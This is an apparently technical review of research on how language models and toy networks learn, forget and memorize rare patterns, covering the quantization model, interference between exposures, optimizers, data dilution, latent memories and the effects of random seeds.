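Huang and colleagues also examined the insides of models that had learned the comparison rule and found a single direction in the first layer that represented the hidden order of the 100 tokens. When they replaced a token's position along this direction with another token's position, the model's answer changed to the correct one for that other token in 96% of cases. There is no obvious reason why a model that had stored a list of pairs would behave this way. Models that represented the order more clearly along such a direction were also more accurate on new pairs.

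The models also seem to learn in order of frequency during a single run. Huang and colleagues compared the inserted comparison rule with two skills that ordinary text already teaches: naming a larger number after "it has increased from x to", and adding two numbers below 100. In each run, the model learned the more frequent tasks first. This result is separate from the utility theorem, which concerns which features a network ends up with, not when it learns them. Huang and colleagues attribute both results to interference, in which updates from common tasks overwrite the rare ones until the model has mostly learned the common ones.

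### The quantization model

The idea that networks learn in order of frequency is older. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that knowledge comes in indivisible units, each of which might be a fact, a small algorithm or some other basic skill. They call these units quanta. In their model, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used quanta first. How often the kth quantum is useful follows a power law:

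p_k ∝ 1 / k^(α+1)

If a network has learned the first n quanta, its loss above the lowest possible level comes from all the others. Adding up their frequencies gives a second power law:

excess loss ∝ 1 / n^α

This explains how a smooth average can hide sudden changes. Each quantum sharply improves the few predictions that depend on it, and averaging many such improvements produces a smooth curve.

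The model also predicts separate effects of size and data. If every quantum takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size. If a network needs a fixed number of examples, τ, to learn any quantum, a dataset of D examples is enough for every quantum with D × p_k ≥ τ, and n grows only as D^(1/(α+1)). With α = 0.4, learning ten times as many quanta takes ten times as many parameters but about 25 times as much data.

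Huang and colleagues' utility is more general because it includes strength as well as frequency. In the basic quantization model, every quantum takes up the same capacity and improves the predictions that use it by the same amount, so only frequency determines the order in which quanta are learned. A network in Huang and colleagues' setting can also learn a task partially, picking up its first feature and missing the rest, while a quantum is learned completely or not at all.

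Michaud and colleagues tested their model on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to tell whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits contained an odd number of ones. Extra bits identified the subtask. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. They learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly. Since every subtask used three bits, the experiment did not test the effect of complexity.

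Rare subtasks were slow to learn, but less so than the theory predicts. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, a subtask one hundredth as common would take 100 times as many steps. The measured relationship implies only about 42 times as many.

For language models, the evidence is weaker. Across six Pythia models, the loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 0.083. If the theory is right, the frequencies of the quanta should fall with a slope of about −1.08. To find possible quanta, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients. Many of the groups reflected a recognizable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and their sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24. The difference of 0.16 is within the method's uncertainty, which they put at 0.2 or more. But this agreement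 is not very informative, because the same method gave a slope of about −1.1 on the artificial dataset, where the true slope was −1.4.

It is also unclear whether language models learn in discrete steps. The loss on most individual tokens improved at several model sizes, not just one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that many predictions depend on several quanta, but the hypothesis is then hard to refute because it fits both sudden and gradual improvement. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

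### Is frequency enough to determine the order?

Later theoretical work supports the link between rare events and power laws. In *How rare events shape the learning curves of hierarchical data*, Kang, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) studied deep networks trained on artificial data in which rules, some much rarer than others, build complex structures. When the rules' frequencies followed a Zipf law with exponent a, classification error fell with the number of examples D as 1/D^(a/(1+a)). The quantization model gives the same form for the effect of data. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from assumptions about the structure of data, instead of assuming it. In that theory, however, networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, not one at a time.

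*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quantization model to motivate a scaling formula in which model size and data jointly limit the number of skills. The benefit of a larger model in this formula depends on how much unique data there is, whereas in the standard formula it is the same at every D. With unlimited data, model size is still the limit in both formulas.

The model's predictions about timing have not held up as well. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that it predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training. The paper offers an alternative, the "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another. Loss then falls equally quickly with size and with training steps, which seems closer to published results, although the paper does not present this as a full description of scaling.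 If something like the Domino model is correct, a rare pattern's frequency is not enough to predict when the network will learn it, because the timing also depends partly on when the network finishes learning the patterns ahead of it.

Skills also depend on one another, which is a more serious objection. The quantization model and Huang and colleagues' toy network both treat skills as independent, an assumption Michaud and colleagues list among the quantization model's limitations. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that skills emerge in a similar order across model families, and that simpler skills tend to emerge before the more complex ones that build on them. A model could therefore learn a common pattern late because that pattern requires a rarer one.

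Dependence between skills also changes how common data affects the learning of rare patterns. If common and rare patterns only compete, removing common data should help the model learn a rare one. But *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites research in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill. In that case, removing the common data could prevent the model from learning the skill. The correct prediction depends on whether the removed data teaches prerequisites, and the utility ranking doesn't include that information.

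Simple statistics describe the order of learning very well for everyday language. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analyzed more than 1,400 versions of language models saved at various stages of training, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. How common a word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how similar its meaning is to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that the models gave to words. As training continued, the models' predictions reflected longer and longer sequences of words. This fits the idea that models learn common, simple patterns first, since any particular long sequence is rarer than the shorter ones inside it. But a model could miss a rare pattern completely without much effect on that 98%, because the figure describes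 behavior across more than 110,000 tokens of ordinary English.

Some evidence also suggests that frequency affects the chance of learning a feature without setting a strict cutoff. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2024), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, trained 20 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and matched the main directions of variation in their last layers. Features that appeared in more images were also present in more of the models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that learning may be similar to randomly sampling features, with common ones more likely to be selected. But part of this correlation may come from the method. They counted an image as containing a feature if any model that had learned the feature detected it there, so features learned by more models had more chances to be counted.

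### Frequency and complexity in real text

To use the utility ranking on a real corpus, a developer would need to know how often a pattern occurs and how strong its features are. In the toy network, the experimenters set both. In the OLMo experiments, they varied only frequency, because they had no good definition of complexity for a natural task. Modular addition seemed harder to learn than comparison, but this doesn't isolate the effect of complexity, because the two rules differ in several ways and the addition runs used shorter training sequences. The result that a model can learn a simpler, rarer pattern instead of a more complex one therefore comes only from linear networks.

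Even frequency is hard to measure. Text can express the same addition as "7 + 5 =", as a sentence in a story or as the total on a receipt, and researchers have not agreed on how to decide which of these teach the same skill. Huang and colleagues searched the training data for particular phrasings of their two natural tasks, which gave them only a lower bound on each task's frequency. They chose artificial rules for the main experiment because they could count every example of each rule. Michaud and colleagues suggested that developers could forecast a capability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text, but for most natural skills nobody yet has a reliable way to make that estimate.

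## Why do models forget rare patterns between exposures?

Unless each exposure to a pattern builds on the last, how often the pattern appears is not a good guide to whether a model learns it. Huang and colleagues used their linear network to work out how much of a rare pattern survives interference from other data between exposures.

### How common tasks lose their pull

In this network, a task changes the shared encoder only through the part of the task that the encoder has not yet captured. Early in training, common tasks dominate the updates because they are frequent and the network still gets them wrong. As the network learns them, their errors shrink and so do their updates, even though they appear as often as before. Huang and colleagues proved an upper limit:

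size of the common tasks' gradient ≤ 2 × √(μ₁ × δ)

Here μ₁ is the utility of the most useful common feature, and δ is the residual, the total utility of what the encoder misses in the common tasks. The proof treats the gradient as a product of two factors. One measures what the encoder misses and has size √δ. The other measures how strongly the encoder's current directions respond to the common tasks and is at most √μ₁. The residual can get close to zero only if the encoder has room for nearly all of the useful common features, so a wider network can bring the gradient from its common tasks closer to zero.

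In the earlier two-task example, task A made up 95% of the training examples and task B's strongest feature had a utility of 0.05. If a network first devotes its whole width to A, the limit falls as follows:

| Width | Utility of the weakest A feature kept | Residual of A | Limit on A's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.440 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 0.238 | 0.203 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.106 | 0.097 | 0.61 |
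| 4 | 0.059 | 0.038 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |

The bound can be far above the actual gradient. If a network already makes the best possible use of its width for A, the average gradient from A is zero, even at width 1, because no small change would improve its performance on A. The gradient becomes nonzero only when an exposure to B moves the network away from this optimum, so we can't tell from the bound alone whether the network will keep what it learned about B.

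### The critical width

Suppose that an exposure to B turns one of the encoder's directions, the one that holds A's weakest kept feature, by an angle θ toward B's strongest feature. The average loss then changes by:

change in loss = (μ_N − u) × sin²θ

μ_N is the utility of the weakest common feature kept at width N, and u is the utility of the rare feature. If μ_N is larger, the loss has risen, and on average later updates turn the direction back. If u is larger, the loss has fallen, and training keeps turning the direction toward B. The critical width is the smallest N at which μ_N is no greater than u.

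At width 4, A's weakest kept feature has a utility of 0.059, which is more than B's 0.05, so B's feature is not kept. At width 5, A's weakest feature is its fifth, with a utility of 0.038, so B's feature replaces it. The critical width is therefore 5, the same width at which B's first feature entered the utility ranking. The ranking came from the lowest possible loss, while this argument comes from how training behaves near a solution, so their agreement means that training has a route to the best solution. There is room for both A's fifth feature and B's first only at width 6.

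Huang and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks on four task mixtures, with frequencies ranging from fairly even to very uneven. In each, they compared the residual of the common tasks with how much of the rarest task the encoder had captured. When the residual was above the predicted threshold, the encoder captured no more of the rarest task than a random encoder would, but below the threshold the captured share rose steeply.

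### What happens during a gap

The critical width is a condition on the average update, and the average includes exposures to B. During a gap there are no such exposures, and only the common tasks pull. Huang and colleagues worked through the simplest case, a network with one direction and two tasks that each need a single feature of strength 1. If the direction starts at a small angle θ₀ toward the rare task, then after G updates on the common task the angle is about:

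θ₀ × e^(−2ηG)

where η is the size of each training step. What the network learned about the rare task therefore decays exponentially with the length of the gap. In a simulation in which the common task made up 90% of the samples, a single neuron ended up serving the common task. With two neurons, one specialized in each task and the network learned both.

The same calculation applies to tasks A and B. A weaker common feature shrinks the angle more slowly, so the exponent becomes −2ηλG, where λ is the strength of A's weakest kept feature. With a step size η of 0.01 and a gap G of 1,000 updates, less than 1% of the angle survives at width 2, about 29% at width 4 and 45% at width 5. At width 6, A leaves one direction free, and the network keeps whatever it has learned from B in that direction. Retention therefore improves gradually with width, and a network just above the critical width can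 still lose over half of what it learns from each exposure before the next one.

To isolate the effect of the gap, Huang and colleagues withheld the rarest task for between 64 and 1,280 steps and then showed it in a concentrated dose, so that its overall frequency was the same in every run. The dose ranged from roughly 20 examples in a batch of 512 at the shortest gap to roughly 400 at the longest. At every width, networks trained with longer gaps had captured less of the rare task by the end of training, and the decline was much steeper in narrow networks. With gaps of 1,280 steps, narrow networks learned some of the task at each dose and lost almost all of it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to make further progress with each dose. The gaps had little effect on the common tasks.

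Forgetting may not account for the whole difference. A batch with 400 rare examples doesn't necessarily change the network's weights 20 times as much as a batch with 20, especially because Huang and colleagues capped gradient size. The model might therefore learn less from concentrated doses as well as forget more between them. But measurements taken between doses show the forgetting directly, and a gradient cap wouldn't explain why narrow networks forget faster.

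### Interference inside language models

Huang and colleagues repeated the gap experiment in OLMo language models, inserting N examples of the comparison rule every N batches, with N set to 1, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Short gaps barely changed the final loss on the rule, but the longest gaps clearly raised it. At a gap of 100 batches, larger models kept more of the improvement from each set of inserted examples.

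They also looked for the cause in the gradients. They computed the direction in which the rule's examples would move the parameters of the first-layer neurons that mattered most for the rule. They then split each training batch's gradient into a part from the rule's tokens and a part from all the other text. Cosine similarity measures how well two directions agree. It is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular.

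In the model with 20 million parameters, the gradient from ordinary text had a similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09 to the rule's direction. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the similarity was less than 0.0001 on average, ± 0.02. Ordinary text therefore moved the small model's neurons along the direction that the rule depended on, but barely did so in the large model. When a batch contained the rule, the similarity of the whole batch's gradient was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in a model with 300 million parameters. In the smallest model, it varied widely whether or not the rule was present.

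These measurements fit the interference account, but they don't show that ordinary text erases the rule. A positive similarity means that training on the other text moved the model, on average, slightly in the direction that helps. Huang and colleagues interpret the values for the smallest model as chance collisions, so the damage would have to come from their variation from batch to batch. Some of that variation comes from geometry, because random directions align more by chance in a smaller space. The smallest model represents each token with 192 numbers, compared with 2,048 in the 1-billion model. For the same number of neurons, this difference alone would make chance similarities about three times as large in the smallest model. The decay curves in the toy network are stronger evidence of forgetting, though only for a linear system.

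### How the optimizer treats rare items

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also affects how far an exposure moves the model. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. A word that makes up one token in a million contributes very little to the average gradient, so the model learns it slowly. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so a parameter with consistently small gradients can still move a reasonable distance. Sign descent uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient, so it moves every parameter by the same amount.

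*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) shows that when language models are trained with gradient descent, the loss falls more slowly on infrequent words than on frequent ones. Adam and sign-based methods are less sensitive to this difference. The effect also appeared in image classifiers and linear models, which suggests that the imbalance itself causes it, rather than something peculiar to language. The paper also proves that, for a linear model trained in infinitely small steps, gradient descent converges slowly on rare classes and sign descent does not.

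Muon is a newer optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. It makes each update about equally strong in all the directions the update contains, so the few directions that common data favors don't dominate. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) compares Muon with gradient descent and Adam on questions about facts, some much rarer than others. Gradient descent did poorly on the rare facts, and Adam did better. Muon matched Adam on the common facts, learned the rare ones faster, and gave more consistent results. Most of the benefit came from using Muon on the feed-forward layers and on the attention matrices that carry content from one token to another, where the model stores most of its associations. Using it only on the matrices that determine which tokens to attend to had little effect.

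These results measure how fast models learn rare items, not how much they forget between exposures. A larger step on a rare item can leave more of it intact at the next exposure, but the optimizer may also enlarge some of the updates that overwrite it. Items also still compete for capacity under Adam. Huang and colleagues trained their toy networks with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and the narrow ones still forgot. Even so, a frequency threshold measured with one optimizer may be wrong for a model trained with another.

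### Dilution in the Hubble models

The theory implies that dilution, which means adding other data while keeping the number of examples of a pattern fixed, should weaken learning because it lengthens the gaps between examples. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of this in language models. It trained eight main models, one for each combination of model size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters), corpus length (100 billion or 500 billion tokens), and data with or without inserted texts.

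The inserted texts covered three kinds of risk: copyright (passages from books and Wikipedia), privacy (biographies, court cases and chat logs) and benchmark contamination (questions from standard tests). Wei and colleagues first removed 7,540 corpus documents that matched an inserted text. They then randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for the smaller sets. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the shorter corpus and 0.016% of the longer one. Because assignment was random, the texts that never appeared provide a fair baseline, whereas in ordinary data a text that appears often may also be simpler or more predictable.

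In the 8-billion-parameter models, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus was longer, on nearly every test. Sixteen copies appear about once every 6 billion tokens in the shorter corpus and once every 31 billion in the longer one. At least for this kind of text, then, a rare pattern's share of the data affects memorization as well as its count.

The experiment shows that dilution works but not exactly why. The longer run had wider gaps between copies, but it also had five times as much other text to learn, which left less spare capacity. Interference and the knapsack account from earlier both predict the result. Huang and colleagues' gap experiments can distinguish the two explanations because they hold the total amount of training fixed, but they covered gaps of at most 100 batches in language models.

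Dilution also did not make the texts safe from memorization. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies of a biography were enough for an attacker who knew most of the other details to identify the missing one almost every time. A single copy of a test question measurably raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. Among models trained on 500 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter model at every number of copies, so enlarging the corpus and the model together may do little to reduce memorization.

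To check whether the inserted texts had affected one another, Wei and colleagues trained three more 1-billion-parameter models, each with the texts for only one kind of risk. Each closely matched the model that had received all the texts. The inserted texts were a small part of the data, so the comparison barely tests interference from the other 99.9%. But it does mean that researchers can test many rare patterns in one expensive run without seriously distorting the results.

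Exposures also don't have to be identical to build on one another. When Wei and colleagues trained models on differently worded versions of each biography instead of exact copies, an attacker could still recover personal details. At high numbers of repetitions, an attacker who knew only a person's name could recover more from the 8-billion-parameter model trained on reworded biographies than from the one trained on exact copies.

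### Early and late exposures

If updates on other data erode a pattern, an exposure near the end of training should affect the final model more than one near the start. Wei and colleagues tested this with six 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. They inserted the same texts into a different half or quarter of each model's training.

When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no memorization of them on these tests. Checkpoints saved during training show that it had learned some of them and then lost them. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread over the whole run. In both cases the copies were about four times as close together as in the evenly spread run, so close spacing did not keep the model from forgetting the early texts during the long stretch without them.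 Wei and colleagues recommend that developers place sensitive data early in training.

*Pythia* (2023), the earlier paper that introduced the Pythia models, concluded instead that order had little effect. It tested whether later sequences are more likely to be memorized by comparing the number of memorized sequences in each batch with a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant rate. The counts fit this distribution extremely well.

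However, a good fit to that distribution is only weak evidence against a trend. Suppose the expected number of memorized sequences per batch rises steadily from 9 at the start of training to 11 at the end. The variance of the counts would be about 10.3, compared with 10 if there were no trend. That difference would be almost impossible to see on a chart, even though sequences at the end would be over 20% more likely to be memorized than those at the start. The test also counted only exact reproduction, so it would have missed partial memorization.

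More sensitive methods later found an effect in the same family of models. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) estimates how much training on a sequence at one step changes the model's performance on that sequence at that step and later. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, had no lasting memorization by this measure, as the interference account would predict for a very small model. The paper attributes the disagreement with the earlier result to different metrics and statistical methods.

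In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the effect to test whether one model derives from another. They ranked training sequences by the probability a model assigned to them and correlated this ranking with the order in which the sequences appeared in training. Because developers shuffle their data, an unrelated model should show no correlation, and a separately trained Pythia model showed almost none. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For all but six, a correlation that strong would occur by chance at most about once in 100 million times. The order of pretraining was therefore still detectable after further training on other data.

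This shows that order matters, but not that it matters much for any one sequence. Kuditipudi and colleagues describe the probabilities of individual sequences as noisy and rely on a trend across many of them. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried to tell from a model's outputs whether a particular text had been in its training data. For models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, their methods barely beat guessing in most settings. They attribute this to training on huge datasets with few passes, and to the blurred line between texts that were in the data and similar ones that were not.

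There is also some evidence that models absorb new text more readily at some stages of training than at others. In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues write that models absorb the most around 10–20% of the way through training, a finding they credit to Duan, Suri and colleagues. This is surprising, since a model has the most unused capacity at the start. Biderman and colleagues suggest that a model may first need to learn enough about language to encode an exact sequence, and that what else is competing for capacity at each stage also matters. Another possible explanation is the step size, which developers usually raise at the start of training and then gradually reduce.

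The evidence for this peak is limited. If it comes from attacks that barely beat guessing, the peak is only a difference between weak signals. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* partly supports it, having estimated larger immediate effects of an exposure earlier in training than later. But Biderman and colleagues also cite evidence that later versions of a model memorize new sequences more readily.

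An early exposure can have a stronger immediate effect than a late one and still leave a smaller trace at the end of training, because its effect has had longer to fade. Suppose an exposure 15% of the way through training has twice the immediate effect of one at 90%, and every effect halves over each fifth of the run. About 5% of the early effect would remain at the end, compared with about 71% of the late one, so the late exposure would leave a trace nearly seven times as large. To predict the outcome for a particular pattern, a developer would need to know both its initial effect and its rate of decay, and there are no reliable estimates of either for large models.

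### Forgotten or only hidden?

All of this assumes that a model has lost a pattern once the pattern stops appearing in its outputs. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) challenged that assumption in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*. They studied sequences that Pythia 1B and Amber 7B had been trained on only once. To exclude trivial text, they kept only sequences that a standard compression program could shrink by less than a fifth. They gave the model 32 tokens from a sequence and counted how many insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn its continuation into the original 64 tokens.

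The number of edits went up and down for individual sequences, while the average and the spread stayed about the same across tens of thousands of training steps. If later training steadily erased these sequences, the number should have risen over time. Most sequences were never memorized, but some that the model could not reproduce at step 10,000 came back almost complete within the next 10,000 steps, although it had not seen them again.

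To find out whether these sequences had been in the parameters all along, Duan, Khona and colleagues added a little random noise to every parameter of the model from step 10,000. They did this 200 times and kept the best continuation. The noise recovered many of the sequences that would later return, but not sequences that the model never reproduced or had not yet seen. Sampling 200 continuations from the unaltered model at each of several levels of randomness did not recover the hidden sequences. However, these had a noticeably lower loss than the others, so a developer could detect them without altering the model.

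It's not certain that the model stored these sequences from a single exposure. Two of the published examples are an automatic reply from a software help channel and a website disclaimer, which both look like standard texts with many slightly different versions. The researchers removed sequences with a repeated stretch of 30 or more tokens, but this filter wouldn't catch a template with small changes every few words. Biderman and colleagues note that apparent memorization after one exposure is often a reconstruction of templated text or frequent patterns. The comparison with unseen sequences doesn't rule this out, because the researchers chose the hidden sequences, but not the unseen ones, for having reappeared.

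The model's loss on a sequence is therefore a better check for developers than whether the model can recite it, but neither can prove that the sequence is gone. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), which covers how fine-tuning can bring back private information, uses "hidden" only to describe behavior, because rarely recovering something with direct prompts doesn't show whether training deleted it or left it intact. The same caution applies to the advice to put sensitive data early in training. Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds on what a model has memorized, so texts from the first quarter of training may have left traces that the tests missed.

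## How much depends on random initialization?

A developer decides how often a pattern appears, when in training it appears and how large the model is, but the random seed is a matter of luck. The seed is an arbitrary number that the training program uses to generate the model's initialization and, in most language-model runs, the order of the data. If two runs that differ only in their seeds learn different rare patterns, no yes-or-no forecast based on the data and the training plan can be right about both runs.

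### What repeated runs agree on

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured how much runs differ by training nine new copies of each of five Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, making ten runs per size with the originals. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across runs, except in two 410-million-parameter runs whose loss had suddenly spiked. Individual answers varied more. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 when two models always agree, was about 0.5 at the end of training. On questions with four equally popular answers, two runs would then give the same answer about 63% of the time.

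Runs disagree most about rare words. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities from five runs of each model. Early in training, the runs became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They moved apart sharply when they began to use context, then slowly became more alike again after about 2,000 steps. The loss kept falling throughout. Runs of larger models became alike again faster, while runs of the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. On infrequent tokens, trained models disagreed more than untrained ones, which agree fairly well because they give nearly the same probability to every token. This is only indirect evidence about rare patterns, because a rare pattern can consist entirely of common words.

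*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) took 151,598 sequences that a model had memorized, removed them from the training data and trained again. The new models could still complete some of them. The number they completed was fairly stable across repeated runs, but the runs did not overlap much in which sequences they completed. The models must have pieced these sequences together from similar text, so runs might agree more about strings that are actually in the data.

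Other evidence suggests that the seed hardly matters. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* scored how strongly a model had memorized each example in a set of movie-review sentences. The rankings from three seeds had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. The results are compatible if the data mostly determines how much memorizing an example needs, while chance determines which borderline examples a particular run stores.

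### How features share space

Runs differ partly because a network can arrange its features in many ways. In Huang and colleagues' linear network, each feature took up a full unit of width. Networks with a nonlinear step can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of the others.

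Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in a network that compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover x:

h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W holds the weights, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error on each feature multiplied by that feature's importance, I.

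The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or it can store the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. Suppose that each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and that b is zero. If the network drops the second feature, it loses that feature's whole signal. If the two share the dimension, it makes an error only when both are active, and the error on each is then the smaller of the two values. The average losses are:

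drop the second: I₂ × p / 3

share: (I₁ + I₂) × p² / 6

If two features are equally important and each is active 5% of the time, having them share a direction adds a twentieth as much loss as dropping one of them. Sharing is better unless the second feature is less than 1/39 as important as the first. If both are always active, sharing is never better than keeping only the more important one. A feature therefore gets its own direction when it is important and the features that might share with it are either often active or not worth keeping.

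*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related threshold in another toy model, where sharing can help only if a feature's kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, large values. It equals 1/p for a feature that is +1 or −1 equally often on a fraction p of inputs and zero on the rest, so such a feature would have to be active on less than a third of inputs.

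A network may also stop representing a feature because it is rare. When Elhage and colleagues had a network represent five equally important features in two dimensions, with each active 5% of the time, the features' directions formed a regular pentagon. As they made one feature rarer, the other directions moved into its space. Past a certain point, the network stopped representing the rare feature and arranged the other four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

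These results describe the best arrangements more than what a single run will do. Elhage and colleagues mapped the two-feature case by training ten models at each setting, discarding the worst, and averaging the rest. In the five-feature experiment, training often settled on an inferior arrangement, so they fitted each model several times and kept the fit with the lowest loss. In *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, Jain (2024) gave the five features unequal frequencies and ran eight seeds per setting. No run kept all five features, and many kept only three.

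### Two features on one neuron by chance

Features can also share a neuron when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic, and Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this case incidental polysemanticity. An earlier write-up of the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism in a network much like Elhage and colleagues', with n features, m neurons and a penalty on the neurons' total activity.

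At the start, each feature has a small random weight to every neuron. Training pushes these weights up in proportion to their size, while the penalty pushes them all down by the same amount. Leaving out constant factors, the size w of a weight changes at the rate:

(1 − L²) × w − λ

where L² is the sum of the feature's squared weights and λ is the strength of the penalty. Weights larger than λ/(1 − L²) grow and smaller ones shrink. As L² approaches 1, this threshold rises and eliminates more weights, until only one neuron represents the feature. It is usually the neuron that had the largest weight for that feature at the start.

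Two features have the same top neuron with probability 1/m, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. The expected number of pairs that collide is therefore:

n(n − 1) / 2m

With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs. A layer of 1,000 neurons would have about 4.95 collisions on average, even though it has ten neurons per feature. With 10,000 neurons, the average is 0.495, and the chance of at least one collision is still 39%. Collisions become unlikely only when the number of neurons is well above the square of the number of features.

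A collision lasts only if the two weights have opposite signs, because the ReLU then removes the interference and both features can stay. If the signs match, the features interfere and at least one has to move to another neuron. The signs are opposite about half the time, so the final number of shared neurons should be about 2.5 with 1,000 neurons and 0.25 with 10,000. In the team's experiments, the number of shared neurons followed this prediction fairly closely as the layer size varied.

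The mechanism depends on special conditions. In the training data, two features never appeared together, so sharing a neuron did no harm. A reader of the write-up predicted that sharing would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes appeared together. The team replied that unrelated features rarely do so in practice, but agreed that this needs testing. Developers also rarely use this kind of penalty, though Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect.

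The seed can therefore determine which other feature shares a neuron with a rare one. The network still learns both features, so incidental polysemanticity does not explain why a pattern would be missing. It might make a rare feature easier to overwrite if its neuron also represents a common one, but these experiments did not test that.

### More neurons, more chances

In other cases, whether the network learns a pattern at all depends on luck. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) studies a puzzle called sparse parity. A light bulb is connected to k of n switches, and flipping any one of these k turns it on or off. The learner sees random switch settings and the resulting state of the bulb, and has to work out which switches matter. Knowing only some of the k switches doesn't help predict the bulb's state, so training has no easy partial solution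 to build on.

A neuron can start close to the answer by chance. Suppose that there are 50 switches, that 4 of them matter, and that each neuron starts with connections to 15 switches at random. The probability that a given neuron's connections include all four is:

(15 × 14 × 13 × 12) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47) ≈ 0.6%

A network with 100 neurons has a 45% chance of containing at least one such neuron, and a network with 1,000 has a 99.7% chance. This neuron also needs less data, because it has to distinguish the right switches from 11 others instead of 46. In Edelman and colleagues' analysis, the number of examples it needs scales with s^(k−1) instead of n^(k−1), where s is the number of starting connections, which works out to about 37 times fewer examples here.

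They also proved a limit on what training can achieve with noisy gradients. For at least one choice of the k switches, the chance of success can exceed δ only if:

parameters × steps × examples ≳ δ × (number of possible sets of k switches) / 2

Model size, training time, data and luck can substitute for one another. In about 200,000 training runs, with widths from 10 to 100,000, wider networks succeeded more often and with less data. At each intermediate setting, only some of the 50 runs succeeded.

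A narrow network could represent the answer to a sparse parity problem but may not find it. Width therefore helps differently than in Huang and colleagues' account, where a network needs a critical width to have room to keep a rare feature. Sparse parity is an extreme case, however. An exact string or a fact gives a useful gradient from its first exposure, so a lucky initialization probably matters less for these than for some rules.

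### Same memorized labels, different predictions

The language-model studies can't isolate the effect of initialization, because their seeds also change the order of the data. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained groups of 20 networks on CIFAR-10, varying only the starting weights within each group. One group learned the true labels of 50,000 images, another learned randomly assigned labels, and a third learned labels for images made of random pixels.

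Networks trained on the true labels made similar predictions on new images. Networks trained on random labels came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Their predicted label for any one new image was equally likely to be any of the ten. The disagreement was even greater with random pixels.

Initialization therefore had little effect on which labels these networks stored, because they had enough capacity to store them all, but it had a large effect on their outputs for other inputs. If a language model has memorized an arbitrary link between a cue and a response, its responses to variations of the cue might similarly depend on the seed. Attri and Guth leave open whether their results extend to language models.

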